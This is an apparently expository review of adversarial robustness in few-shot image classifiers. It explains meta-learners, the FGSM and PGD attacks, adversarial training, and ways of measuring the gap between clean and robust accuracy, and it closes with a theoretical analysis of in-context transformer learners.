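# Adversarial robustness of few-shot learners: the gap between accuracy on clean and on perturbed inputs

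## Few-shot learning and adversarial examples

Few-shot learning trains models to recognise new categories from a handful of labelled examples of each. It matters wherever labels are expensive or data are scarce. Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, give drug discovery and rare animal species as examples. Most of the research concerns images, and researchers usually rank systems by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly.

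An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a system misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated kind and strength. It can be far lower than clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without an attack. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked three standard few-shot learners with clean accuracies above 70% and measured a robust accuracy of 0%.

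### One task, from support set to prediction

Mini-ImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs, is a standard benchmark for few-shot learning. To build a test task from it, a researcher draws five classes at random and takes one labelled photograph of each. These five photographs are the support set. The researcher then draws more photographs of the same classes to form the query set, which the learner has to classify. This is a 5-way 1-shot task; in general, an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each (some papers swap the two letters). *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee et al., 2019) uses 15 query photographs per class, 75 in all. Many papers say "episode" instead of "task".

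A typical few-shot classifier has two parts. The feature extractor is a neural network that turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector. The head is a much smaller classifier that turns a feature vector into one probability per class. The extractor's weights come from earlier training, while the head is built for each new task from the feature vectors of the five support photographs. Each query photograph then passes through both parts, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

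Always naming the same class would score 20% on such a task, the chance level. Accuracy on a single task depends heavily on which photographs are drawn, so published accuracies are averages over many tasks. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) used 600 tasks for Mini-ImageNet in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, and Bertinetto and colleagues used 10,000.

The five classes are also new to the model. In ordinary image classification the test consists of new images of familiar classes. Few-shot benchmarks keep the classes apart as well: training uses the base classes, testing uses the novel classes, and a third group serves for choosing settings along the way. Five datasets recur in the literature on robustness:

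- Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character by different people.
- Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of 600 photographs, each 84 by 84 pixels, and the usual split assigns 64 classes to training, 16 to validation and 20 to testing.
- CIFAR-FS, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced as a quicker alternative, divides the 100 classes of the older CIFAR-100 collection in the same proportions, with images of only 32 by 32 pixels.
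- CUB consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- TieredImageNet groups 608 classes into 34 broad categories and keeps whole categories apart, so that the 160 test classes resemble the 351 training classes less than they would after a random split.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-learning prepares a model for such tests by training it on small tasks drawn from the base classes, each with its own support set and query set. In the inner loop, the model adapts to one task's support set. In the outer loop, the training procedure computes the adapted model's loss on that task's query set and updates the shared parameters so that the model performs better after its next adaptation. The loss grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class.

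Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, write this as a two-level optimisation problem. The lower level computes each task's weights from the support set, and the upper level adjusts the shared parameters to minimise the query loss under those weights. The upper level needs the derivative of the query loss through the whole adaptation, so the adaptation must be differentiable and fast enough to run many thousands of times. Much of the early work on robustness studies four learners that meet these requirements in different ways.

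MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It adapts by ordinary gradient descent. If θ stands for the shared starting weights and S for the support set, one step of adaptation gives

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; S),

where α is the step size and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the support loss rises fastest. The outer loop evaluates the query loss at θ′ but updates θ, so it differentiates through a gradient step and needs second derivatives. Dropping them costs little: on 5-way 1-shot Mini-ImageNet Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% without them and 48.7% with them. MAML moves every weight in the network during adaptation, including those of the feature extractor.

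ProtoNet, the prototypical network of Snell and colleagues, adapts to a new task without gradient steps. It averages the feature vectors of each class's support examples into a class centre, measures the squared distance from a query's feature vector to each centre, and converts the distances into probabilities, with the nearest centre getting the highest. In a 1-shot task, the centre is the feature vector of the single example. With squared distance, the rule is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights for a class are twice its centre. All the trained parameters "lie in the embedding function" (the feature extractor), as *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) puts it, so the head has none of its own.

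R2-D2, the method of Bertinetto and colleagues, fits its head by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. Stack the support feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let Y hold a 1 in the column of each example's class and 0 elsewhere. The head is the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², and a formula gives it directly:

W = Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Y.

Because there are few examples, this form of the equation requires inverting only a small matrix. In the 5-way 1-shot task on Mini-ImageNet, X has 5 rows and 72,576 columns, but the matrix to invert is only 5 by 5. A learned scale and offset then turn the regression outputs into usable class scores.

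MetaOptNet, from Lee and colleagues, uses a linear support vector machine as its head, with one weight vector per class. Fitting it means trying to make the correct class's score exceed every other score by a fixed margin, with a penalty for each violation. The solution has no closed formula, but the problem is convex and has a single optimum, and the conditions that define this optimum give the derivatives for the outer loop. The small size of few-shot tasks also helps here, because an equivalent version of the problem has one variable for each pair of support example and class, or 25 in a 5-way 1-shot task. Three iterations of the solver are enough in practice.

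ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet use the same feature extractor weights, learned on the base classes, for every novel task. Only MAML changes these weights during adaptation.

The choice of head affects clean accuracy less than the differences between the heads' methods suggest. When Lee and colleagues tested three heads on the same small four-layer extractor, class centres, ridge regression and the support vector machine scored 53.5%, 53.2% and 52.9% on 5-way 1-shot Mini-ImageNet. On a larger twelve-layer extractor, the order reversed, with scores of 59.3%, 61.4% and 62.6%. Changing the extractor affected accuracy more than changing the head did, so when published learners differ in both, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between them comes from the head.

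All four learners minimise the same kind of objective. Write A(θ, S) for the parameters that result when a model with shared parameters θ adapts to support set S, and (x, y) for a query image and its label. Meta-learning then seeks to

minimise over θ: E [ L(A(θ, S), x, y) ],

where E denotes the average over tasks and their query images. Only unaltered query images enter this expression. Training procedures do often flip, crop or recolour the photographs at random, as Lee and colleagues do, but they choose these changes without regard to the model's mistakes. Nothing in the objective refers to the loss at the worst point in the neighbourhood of x.

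### Small changes chosen for the worst

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that cause a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. They credit the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others. To make "small" exact, researchers choose a way of measuring the change and set a limit on it, called the perturbation budget, ε. The usual measure is the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. A digital photograph typically stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every red, green and blue value to move up or down by at most eight levels.

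Small perturbations can have a large effect because an image contains so many values. A Mini-ImageNet photograph has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of these values, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights have average magnitude m. As Goodfellow and colleagues show, an attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × 21,168. At ε = 8/255, the increase is about 664m, as much as changing 664 values of average weight from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, moving each value by ε in a random direction would typically shift the score by less than 5m. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

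### FGSM and PGD

The argument leads directly to an attack. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

FGSM moves each colour value up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss according to the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that every image attack must produce a valid image, so the attacker clips any value outside the range from 0 to 255. FGSM needs only one gradient computation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. It uses the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide to how the loss behaves once the values have changed by ε.

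Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both testing and training. Against a few-shot learner, Goldblum and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 steps. For one query image the attack runs as follows:

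1. The learner adapts to the unaltered support set, which fixes the model under attack. (Attackers can also tamper with the support set, which is a separate problem.)
2. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the query image.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true class with respect to the image. The computation passes back through both the head and the feature extractor, so it requires full access to the adapted model.
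4. Each colour value moves by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. The attacker clips any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back into it. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model misclassifies the image or the 20 steps run out.

A colour value can move from its original level to the edge of the budget in four steps and from one edge to the other in eight, so 20 steps leave room to reverse direction more than once. FGSM is the special case with a single step of size ε from the original image.

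Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst permitted change by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the perturbed images lay far apart. The researchers conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses, but concede that isolated points with higher losses could exist. Their experiments used ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Work on few-shot learners adopted the attack and its settings.

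### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. For an ordinary classifier with parameters θ, Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a problem with two opposing parts:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of finding parameters for which even that highest loss is low. In practice, each round of training runs PGD against the current model, replaces the clean images with the perturbed ones, and takes an ordinary training step on them. The attack has to be rerun every round because adversarial examples found for the old weights may not work against the updated model.

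An early version of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, weighted the loss on clean images and on FGSM examples equally. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so almost all of the benefit came from perturbing images in the worst direction rather than from making them more varied. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

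If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value of the objective would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget could fool the model on the training data. PGD searches for the maximum but may not find it, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the search. It also does not cover budgets or types of perturbation that training did not include.

The formula also has a single set of parameters θ, whereas a few-shot learner has shared parameters and parameters it derives from each support set. Perturbed images could enter the inner loop, the outer loop or both, and Wang and colleagues set the strength of the defence separately for each loop.

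## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the size of the gap

Once a few-shot learner has adapted to a support set S, it is an ordinary classifier. Write f_S(x) for the class that the adapted model predicts for an image x, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is then

C = E [ 1{f_S(x) = y} ],

where E again denotes the average over tasks and their query images. Robust accuracy allows an attacker to change each query image before it reaches the model:

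R(ε) = E [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{f_S(x + δ) = y} ].

A query image counts towards R(ε) only if the prediction stays correct for every change within the budget. The support set stays unaltered in both formulas. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) defines the corresponding error rate for a single two-class task as the probability that at least one permitted change puts the query on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Kumano's definition limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of its largest entry. Published figures are averages over many such tasks, so a learner can be robust on some tasks and fail on others without this being visible in the average.

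R(ε) can never exceed C, because the budget always allows leaving the image unchanged, and it can only fall or stay level as ε grows. The gap, C − R(ε), is therefore the share of query images that the learner classifies correctly when unchanged but would misclassify after some permitted change. Its size depends on ε, so a reported gap has a definite meaning only when the budget is given with it.

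### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Researchers cannot try every permitted perturbation, so they run an attack such as PGD and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap. Running a second attack, and counting only the images the model classifies correctly under both, can lower measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

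A stronger attack sometimes lowers measured robust accuracy only slightly. Goldblum and colleagues trained an R2-D2 model on attacked query images, a method they call adversarial querying (AQ). On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, its accuracy was 31.52% against PGD with one random starting point and 30.31% against PGD with 20 starting points per image.

The gap can also be almost as large as the clean accuracy itself. *Robust Few-Shot Ensemble Learning with Focal Diversity-Based Pruning* (Tekin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on a ProtoNet with a clean accuracy of 51.72% on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet. Perturbations computed for a different learner reduced its accuracy to 28.16%, and an attack using ProtoNet's own gradients reduced it to 0.60%. The model had almost no robustness, and the 28.16% reflects only the weakness of the perturbations computed for the other learner.

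### Random noise and natural shift are different tests

Machine-learning papers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to random noise. Measuring this replaces the minimum over δ in the formula with an average over randomly drawn δ. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, so accuracy under random noise within the budget is at least R(ε) and usually far higher.

*ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of one few-shot network under both FGSM and Gaussian noise on 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. Without training on perturbed examples, the network's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 50.5% under FGSM of strength 0.10, and to 35.6% at strength 0.30. Under Gaussian noise, it stayed at or above 83.0%. The comparison is rough because the paper applies FGSM to feature maps inside the network and Gaussian noise to the images, but FGSM reduced accuracy more, as expected.

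Other tests apply one fixed change to every image. *ALPINE* (2026), a paper on a few-shot method, measures robustness by accuracy with a 50% mask over the centre of each image and with the whole image shifted by 25%. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, ProtoNet scored 40.36% with the mask and 41.50% with the shift. A person would notice either change at once and could easily miss a perturbation of 8/255, but the small perturbation does far more damage because the attacker computes it from the model's own gradients.

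In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unaltered but come from a different source than the training images. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) took large pretrained models, trained them further on 1, 5 or about 13 labelled images per class, and tested them on five shifted versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The shifted versions include sketches, paintings and sculptures, and objects photographed from odd angles or against unusual backgrounds. The researchers also used wildlife photographs from camera traps at new locations and tissue scans from different hospitals. The classes are the same in training and testing, unlike in the few-shot tasks described above.

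ImageNet-A is closer to an attack than the other four collections because its makers selected photographs that a standard network misclassifies. But they used existing photographs and did not alter them to target the model under test.

The benchmark's measures of robustness also differ from the gap. On ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images tends to rise with accuracy on ordinary ones, so a better model would look more robust merely for being better. To correct for this, Singh and colleagues fit a curve β to a set of standard models. For any accuracy on ordinary images, β gives the accuracy on shifted images that one would expect. They then compute two quantities for a method meant to improve robustness:

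- effective robustness, ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on ordinary images)
- relative robustness, τ = (accuracy on shifted images with the method) − (the same accuracy without it)

A method counts as an improvement only if both are positive, because a method can raise ρ while making the model less accurate on ordinary and shifted images. Several methods that meet this standard with full training data fail to meet it with little data, and no pretrained model performed best on every dataset. These findings are useful to anyone who deploys a model on a new kind of camera, but they don't include an estimate of R(ε).

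### Undefended learners at a budget of 8/255

For natural shift, clean accuracy is often a fair guide to robustness. Under attack it gives no guidance at all for learners without a defence. Goldblum and colleagues trained ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet in the usual way and ran 20-step PGD against them, with 150,000 query images behind each figure:

| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
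|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, clean | 43.26% | 70.23% | 59.56% | 79.66% |
| R2-D2, clean | 55.22% | 73.02% | 68.36% | 82.81% |
| MetaOptNet, clean | 60.65% | 78.12% | 70.99% | 84.11% |
| Each of them, attacked | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With 150,000 queries, an accuracy that rounds to 0.00% means at most seven correct answers. The gap then equals the clean accuracy, so it is largest for the learner with the best clean accuracy. MetaOptNet has the highest clean accuracy in every column and ProtoNet the lowest, but all the learners score 0.00% under attack. Moving from one labelled example per class to five raises clean accuracy by 13 to 27 points but does not change robust accuracy.

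MAML, which adjusts the whole network to each task, fares no better on photographs: its accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet falls from 60.25% to 0.03%.

The result also holds for larger networks. Tekin and colleagues repeated the test on Mini-ImageNet with six undefended learners that all used an 18-layer feature extractor, attacking them with 20-step PGD at the same budget. No learner's accuracy under attack exceeded 0.65%. DeepEMD, which compares images region by region, had the highest clean accuracy, 80.51% in the 5-shot test, but its accuracy under attack was 0.01% or less.

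Clean accuracy remains a poor guide to robust accuracy even among learners that have some robustness. After AQ training, MetaOptNet is more accurate than R2-D2 on clean 5-shot Mini-ImageNet images (60.71% against 57.87%) but less accurate under attack (28.08% against 31.52%).

A score of zero at 8/255 does not show how much smaller a budget would have been enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Two learners that both score 0.00% at 8/255 could differ considerably at 1/255, and these experiments would not reveal the difference.

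### How an easy dataset hides the gap

On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the same kind of test lowers accuracy much less. Goldblum and colleagues found that an undefended MAML fell from 97.12% clean accuracy to 82.28% under attack in the 5-shot setting, and from 91.50% to 68.46% in the 1-shot setting. The same algorithm keeps only 0.03% accuracy under attack on Mini-ImageNet, so testing on Omniglot alone could overstate MAML's natural robustness.

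The images themselves probably explain this. An Omniglot character is a dark stroke on a light background, so ink and paper differ by nearly the whole brightness range, while a budget of 8/255 is only about 3% of that range. The attacker can turn the strokes slightly grey but cannot erase one or draw another. Researchers also usually shrink these drawings to 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the attacker can combine small changes to only 784 values, compared with 21,168 in a Mini-ImageNet photograph. In photographs, the differences between two dog breeds, for example, can be faint and spread over thousands of pixels, so an attacker with a small budget can imitate or cancel them.

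Even on Omniglot, the attack raises the 5-shot error rate from 2.88% to 17.72%, about six times as many mistakes. This increase is easy to overlook because accuracy starts high and is still about 82% under attack.

### Chance level as the yardstick

The right baseline for robust accuracy is chance level, not zero. In a balanced 5-way task, a classifier that always gives the same answer has 20% accuracy, and this stays at 20% under attack at any perturbation budget because the answer does not depend on the image. An undefended learner that scores 0% under attack therefore does worse than one that ignores the image.

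Scores under PGD can fall below chance because the attack pushes the model towards a wrong answer rather than making it guess at random. Against an undefended model whose predictions depend on the image, this succeeds nearly every time, so the model is wrong far more often than it would be if it guessed.

The gap alone is a poor measure of robustness because a defence can shrink it by giving up clean accuracy. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer to every input has equal clean and robust accuracies, so its gap is zero. Goldblum and colleagues report a case that comes close. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, a MAML model with AQ training scores 21.42% on clean images and 17.9% under attack. The gap has shrunk from 45 points to 3.5, but the model can barely classify even clean images.

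A better summary compares how far each accuracy lies above chance. For an N-way task, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the attack is

s = (R − 1/N) / (C − 1/N).

A value of 1 means that the attack costs nothing, 0 means that the attacked model is no better than a constant answer, and a negative value means that it is worse. For the AQ-trained R2-D2 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet,

s = (31.52 − 20) / (57.87 − 20) = 11.52 / 37.87 ≈ 30%.

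In the 1-shot setting,

s = (20.59 − 20) / (37.91 − 20) = 0.59 / 17.91 ≈ 3%.

The raw figures give a very different impression. Dividing robust by clean accuracy gives 54% in both settings, as if the model kept about half of its ability whether it had one labelled example per class or five. In fact nearly all of the 1-shot model's robust score is what a constant answer would earn. The same calculation for all four settings in which Goldblum and colleagues tested this learner gives:

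| AQ-trained R2-D2 | Clean | Attacked | Attacked ÷ clean | Share above chance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 37.91% | 20.59% | 54% | 3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 57.87% | 31.52% | 54% | 30% |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 52.38% | 32.33% | 62% | 38% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 69.25% | 44.80% | 65% | 50% |

The 1-shot result on Mini-ImageNet is also fragile. Its margin over chance is 0.59 points, which exceeds the sampling error of 0.13 points or less reported by Goldblum and colleagues. But it was measured using PGD from a single starting point. In the 5-shot test, using 20 starting points lowered the score by 1.21 points, and a drop half as large would eliminate the 1-shot margin. ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, with the same training, score below chance on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, at 17.69% and 18.37%.

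If an attacker can alter every query, a model that scores near 20% under attack is about as useful as a constant answer, which is also correct for one image in five. The model may still have learned something, because the images it classifies correctly against every change that PGD finds can come from any of the five classes, while a constant answer is correct for only one.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

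No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of ProtoNet, R2-D2, MetaOptNet and MAML with current attacks. Recent few-shot papers that discuss robustness mostly measure something else. *ALPINE* includes ProtoNet and MAML but only masks and shifts the images. Lee, Dam and colleagues use the one-step FGSM attack only on their own network, which they compare with ProtoNet, MetaOptNet and other methods on clean accuracy alone. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) runs adversarial few-shot tests on 11 datasets, but on pretrained models that link images with text. Its best method's average score, the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, is 19.96% with one example per class and 30.11% with sixteen.

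In the nearest recent measurement, by Kumano, the attacker alters the query images and leaves the labelled examples clean. The models are six-layer transformers that learn in context, meaning that they receive the labelled examples as input and adapt without changing their weights. As in the older benchmarks, the test classes do not occur in training. With standard training, the attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 27.6% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 23.8% on Caltech-256, two collections of photographs. Both robust scores are below the 50% that a constant answer would get, since the tasks have only two classes. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet, barely above that level, and to 62.4% on Caltech-256.

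Few-shot detectors of faulty products show the same pattern. Researchers score them by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random faulty item above a random sound one, so a random ranking earns 50%. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), PGD reduced the scores of undefended detectors from above 75% to between about 21% and 34%, which means that under attack they usually ranked sound items above faulty ones.

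The lack of a modern repeat matters little for the undefended learners, because their measured robust accuracy is already at or near zero and a stronger attack could barely lower it. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, reduces the accuracy of nearly all ordinary image classifiers without robust training to below 10%. The lack of a repeat matters more for the AQ-trained learners, because their scores are upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower. The 30% of above-chance accuracy that R2-D2 appears to keep on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet is also an upper bound.

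## Why training for clean accuracy leaves a learner without robustness

Three explanations could account for an undefended few-shot learner's score of 0% under attack. Its training objective uses only unaltered images, so training does not favour robust solutions over fragile ones. Its feature extractor may magnify small changes to an image until no head can classify the result correctly. And its support set may be too small, because robust classification may take more than one or five examples per class, however the learner is trained. The corresponding remedies are a new loss, a new extractor or more labelled examples. The evidence suggests that the objective causes the fragility and that the fragility is located in the extractor. The scarcity of examples explains why the learner cannot correct it while adapting to a task.

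### A weak but precise feature

A problem with two classes and two features shows how the best classifier for clean inputs can be one of the worst under attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, where

μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01).

One feature is strong but noisy, with class means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1. The other is weak but precise, with class means only 0.4 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker may move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to b = 0.5, about a quarter of the distance between the class means.

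A linear classifier with weights h predicts the sign of h·x. Its error under attack follows in three steps:

1. The prediction is correct when y(h·x) is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length b can lower this quantity by at most b‖h‖. The attacker achieves the maximum by moving the input straight against the weights, with δ = −yb·h/‖h‖.
2. The classifier therefore errs on the attacked input exactly when y(h·x) ≤ b‖h‖.
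3. Over random inputs, y(h·x) has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ·h and variance hᵀΣh.

Together these give

robust error = Φ( −(μ·h − b‖h‖) / √(hᵀΣh) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting b = 0 gives the clean error. If the budget limits the largest single change instead of the Euclidean length, the same steps hold with ε times the sum of the absolute weights in place of b‖h‖.

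The clean error is lowest for h = Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each feature's mean by its variance and gives the weights (1, 20). The formula yields the following errors for this classifier and three others:

| Weights (noisy, precise) | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), noisy feature only | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| (0, 1), precise feature only | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| (1, 20), best on clean inputs | 1.3% | 98.8% |
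| (1, 0.43), best under attack | 13.9% | 29.4% |

The classifier with weights (1, 20) gives an average input of the positive class a score of 5, of which the precise feature contributes 4. The attack subtracts b‖h‖ = 10 from that score. It changes the precise feature almost exclusively, because the weight on that feature is 20 times larger. The input moves from (1, 0.2) to about (0.98, −0.30), which is past the negative class's mean of −0.2 on the precise feature, and its score drops to −5.

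The feature is reliable against random noise but not against an attacker. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so a class difference of 0.4 is easy to detect, but the attacker's budget is 0.5, which is larger than that difference. Training on clean inputs sets the weights according to the noise alone and doesn't account for the attacker.

The best weights under attack are

h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = b.

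The formula is the clean one with τ, here about 0.85, added to every feature's variance. The variances rise from 1 and 0.01 to 1.85 and 0.86, so the precise feature loses nearly all of its advantage.

No classifier, linear or not, can do better against this attacker. Kumano's proof, which credits closely related results to earlier work, considers an attacker who shifts every input by −yτh. In the example, this shift is 0.46 on the noisy feature and 0.198 on the precise one, which uses the whole budget of 0.5. It cancels almost all of the 0.2 by which the precise feature distinguishes the classes and leaves class means of about ±(0.54, 0.002). Even the best classifier for this shift would misclassify 29.4% of the shifted inputs, and the weights (1, 0.43) achieve that rate. The clean-trained classifier's error is 98.8%, of which 29.4 points are unavoidable and the other 69 result from its weights.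 Using the weights (1, 0.43) instead avoids those 69 points but raises the clean error from 1.3% to 13.9%.

### The same failure across many tasks

The example has one fixed classification problem, whereas a few-shot learner faces a new one each time. Kumano's main theorems cover this case, for transformers that learn in context. Each task is a two-class Gaussian problem in d dimensions, with inputs of the form

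x = y·U·a,

where a is a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a rotation or reflection drawn at random for the task. All tasks share μ and Σ. A new task therefore contains the same strong and weak features as the old ones, but they point in new directions, which the learner has to find from N labelled examples. As before, the attacker moves only the query, here by a Euclidean distance smaller than the length of μ.

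The learner is a linear transformer, a simplified transformer without the usual softmax step. Its input is a matrix Z with one column per labelled example, holding the input vector above its label, and a last column for the query with 0 in place of the label. Each layer adds

(1/N) · P Z M Zᵀ Q Z

to Z. P and Q are trained matrices that differ from layer to layer, and M is a mask that keeps the query from influencing the processing of the examples. After L layers, the number in the query's label position is the score. For any given set of examples, this score is a linear function of the query, so the model builds a new linear classifier for each task without changing its trained parameters. The worst perturbation is then known exactly, and the theory needs no attack such as PGD to approximate it.

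Kumano compares standard training of this model on T tasks with adversarial training that perturbs only the queries. Kumano measures both against the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on a task, even with full knowledge of the task's distribution.

- With adversarial training, the model's robust error on any task of the family exceeds this minimum by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/N, up to a constant factor and with high probability.
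- With standard training, the robust error stays above the minimum by a fixed positive amount, even with infinitely many tasks and infinitely many examples in each.

Both statements assume a model with at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the features that help distinguish the classes. (If the features are correlated, r is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ.) The failure of standard training also requires r to be at least 2. In the two-feature problem, r is 2 and the fixed amount is the same 69 points.

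Standard training does not produce robustness because the model learns to reproduce the clean optimum in every task. With unlimited data, a model trained on clean queries applies the weights Σ⁻¹μ, rotated to suit the task, while a model trained on attacked queries applies (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The architecture can represent either, because each layer lets the model multiply by the covariance matrix Σ once more, so L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. In the two-feature problem, the clean optimum is 101μ − 100Σμ and the robust optimum is proportional to 1.17μ − 0.63Σμ. Two layers are enough for both, and only the loss determines which one training finds.

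The depth condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kumano's simulations with r = 10, a two-layer model trained adversarially already came close to the minimum. Adversarially trained models improved with depth, and a ten-layer one essentially reached the minimum. A ten-layer model with standard training remained far from it.

The condition on r also means that the training objective leads to avoidable fragility only when some features are more precise than others, as in the two-feature problem. If all informative features have the same variance, adding τ to every variance changes only the length of the weight vector, so the clean and robust optima coincide and leaving attacks out of the objective does no harm.

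The same difference in weights lowers the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy, by 12.6 points in the two-feature problem. Kumano proves that, for r of at least 2, this loss persists even with unlimited tasks and examples. More data can bring each model closer to its own optimum, but the two models have different optima.

A simulation with 100 dimensions and 1,000 training tasks shows both effects at finite sizes. Kumano trained ten-layer models with different numbers of labelled examples per task and measured their accuracy on new tasks:

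| Examples per task | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 39.6% | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

With standard training, more examples raised clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell from 63.5% with ten examples to 39.6% with 500. A likely reason is that more examples let the model estimate the fragile weights Σ⁻¹μ more accurately. If a shortage of examples were the main cause of fragility, robust accuracy should have risen. These robust accuracies vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 21 points, so the differences among the lower rows mean little, but the drop from ten examples to 500 is well outside that variation.

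### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe a narrow family of tasks, with Gaussian inputs and only two classes. Every task has the same μ and Σ, so a new task never depends on a kind of feature that was absent from training, whereas the novel classes of an image benchmark might. The constants in the bounds may also depend on the dimension and the distribution.

The main theorems also assume that training finds the best possible parameters. Kumano's proof that a gradient method finds them covers only a two-layer model with r of at most 2, where training adjusts a single matrix in the last layer. Kumano reports using AI tools to formulate claims and supply key steps of the proofs, then checking every proof independently.

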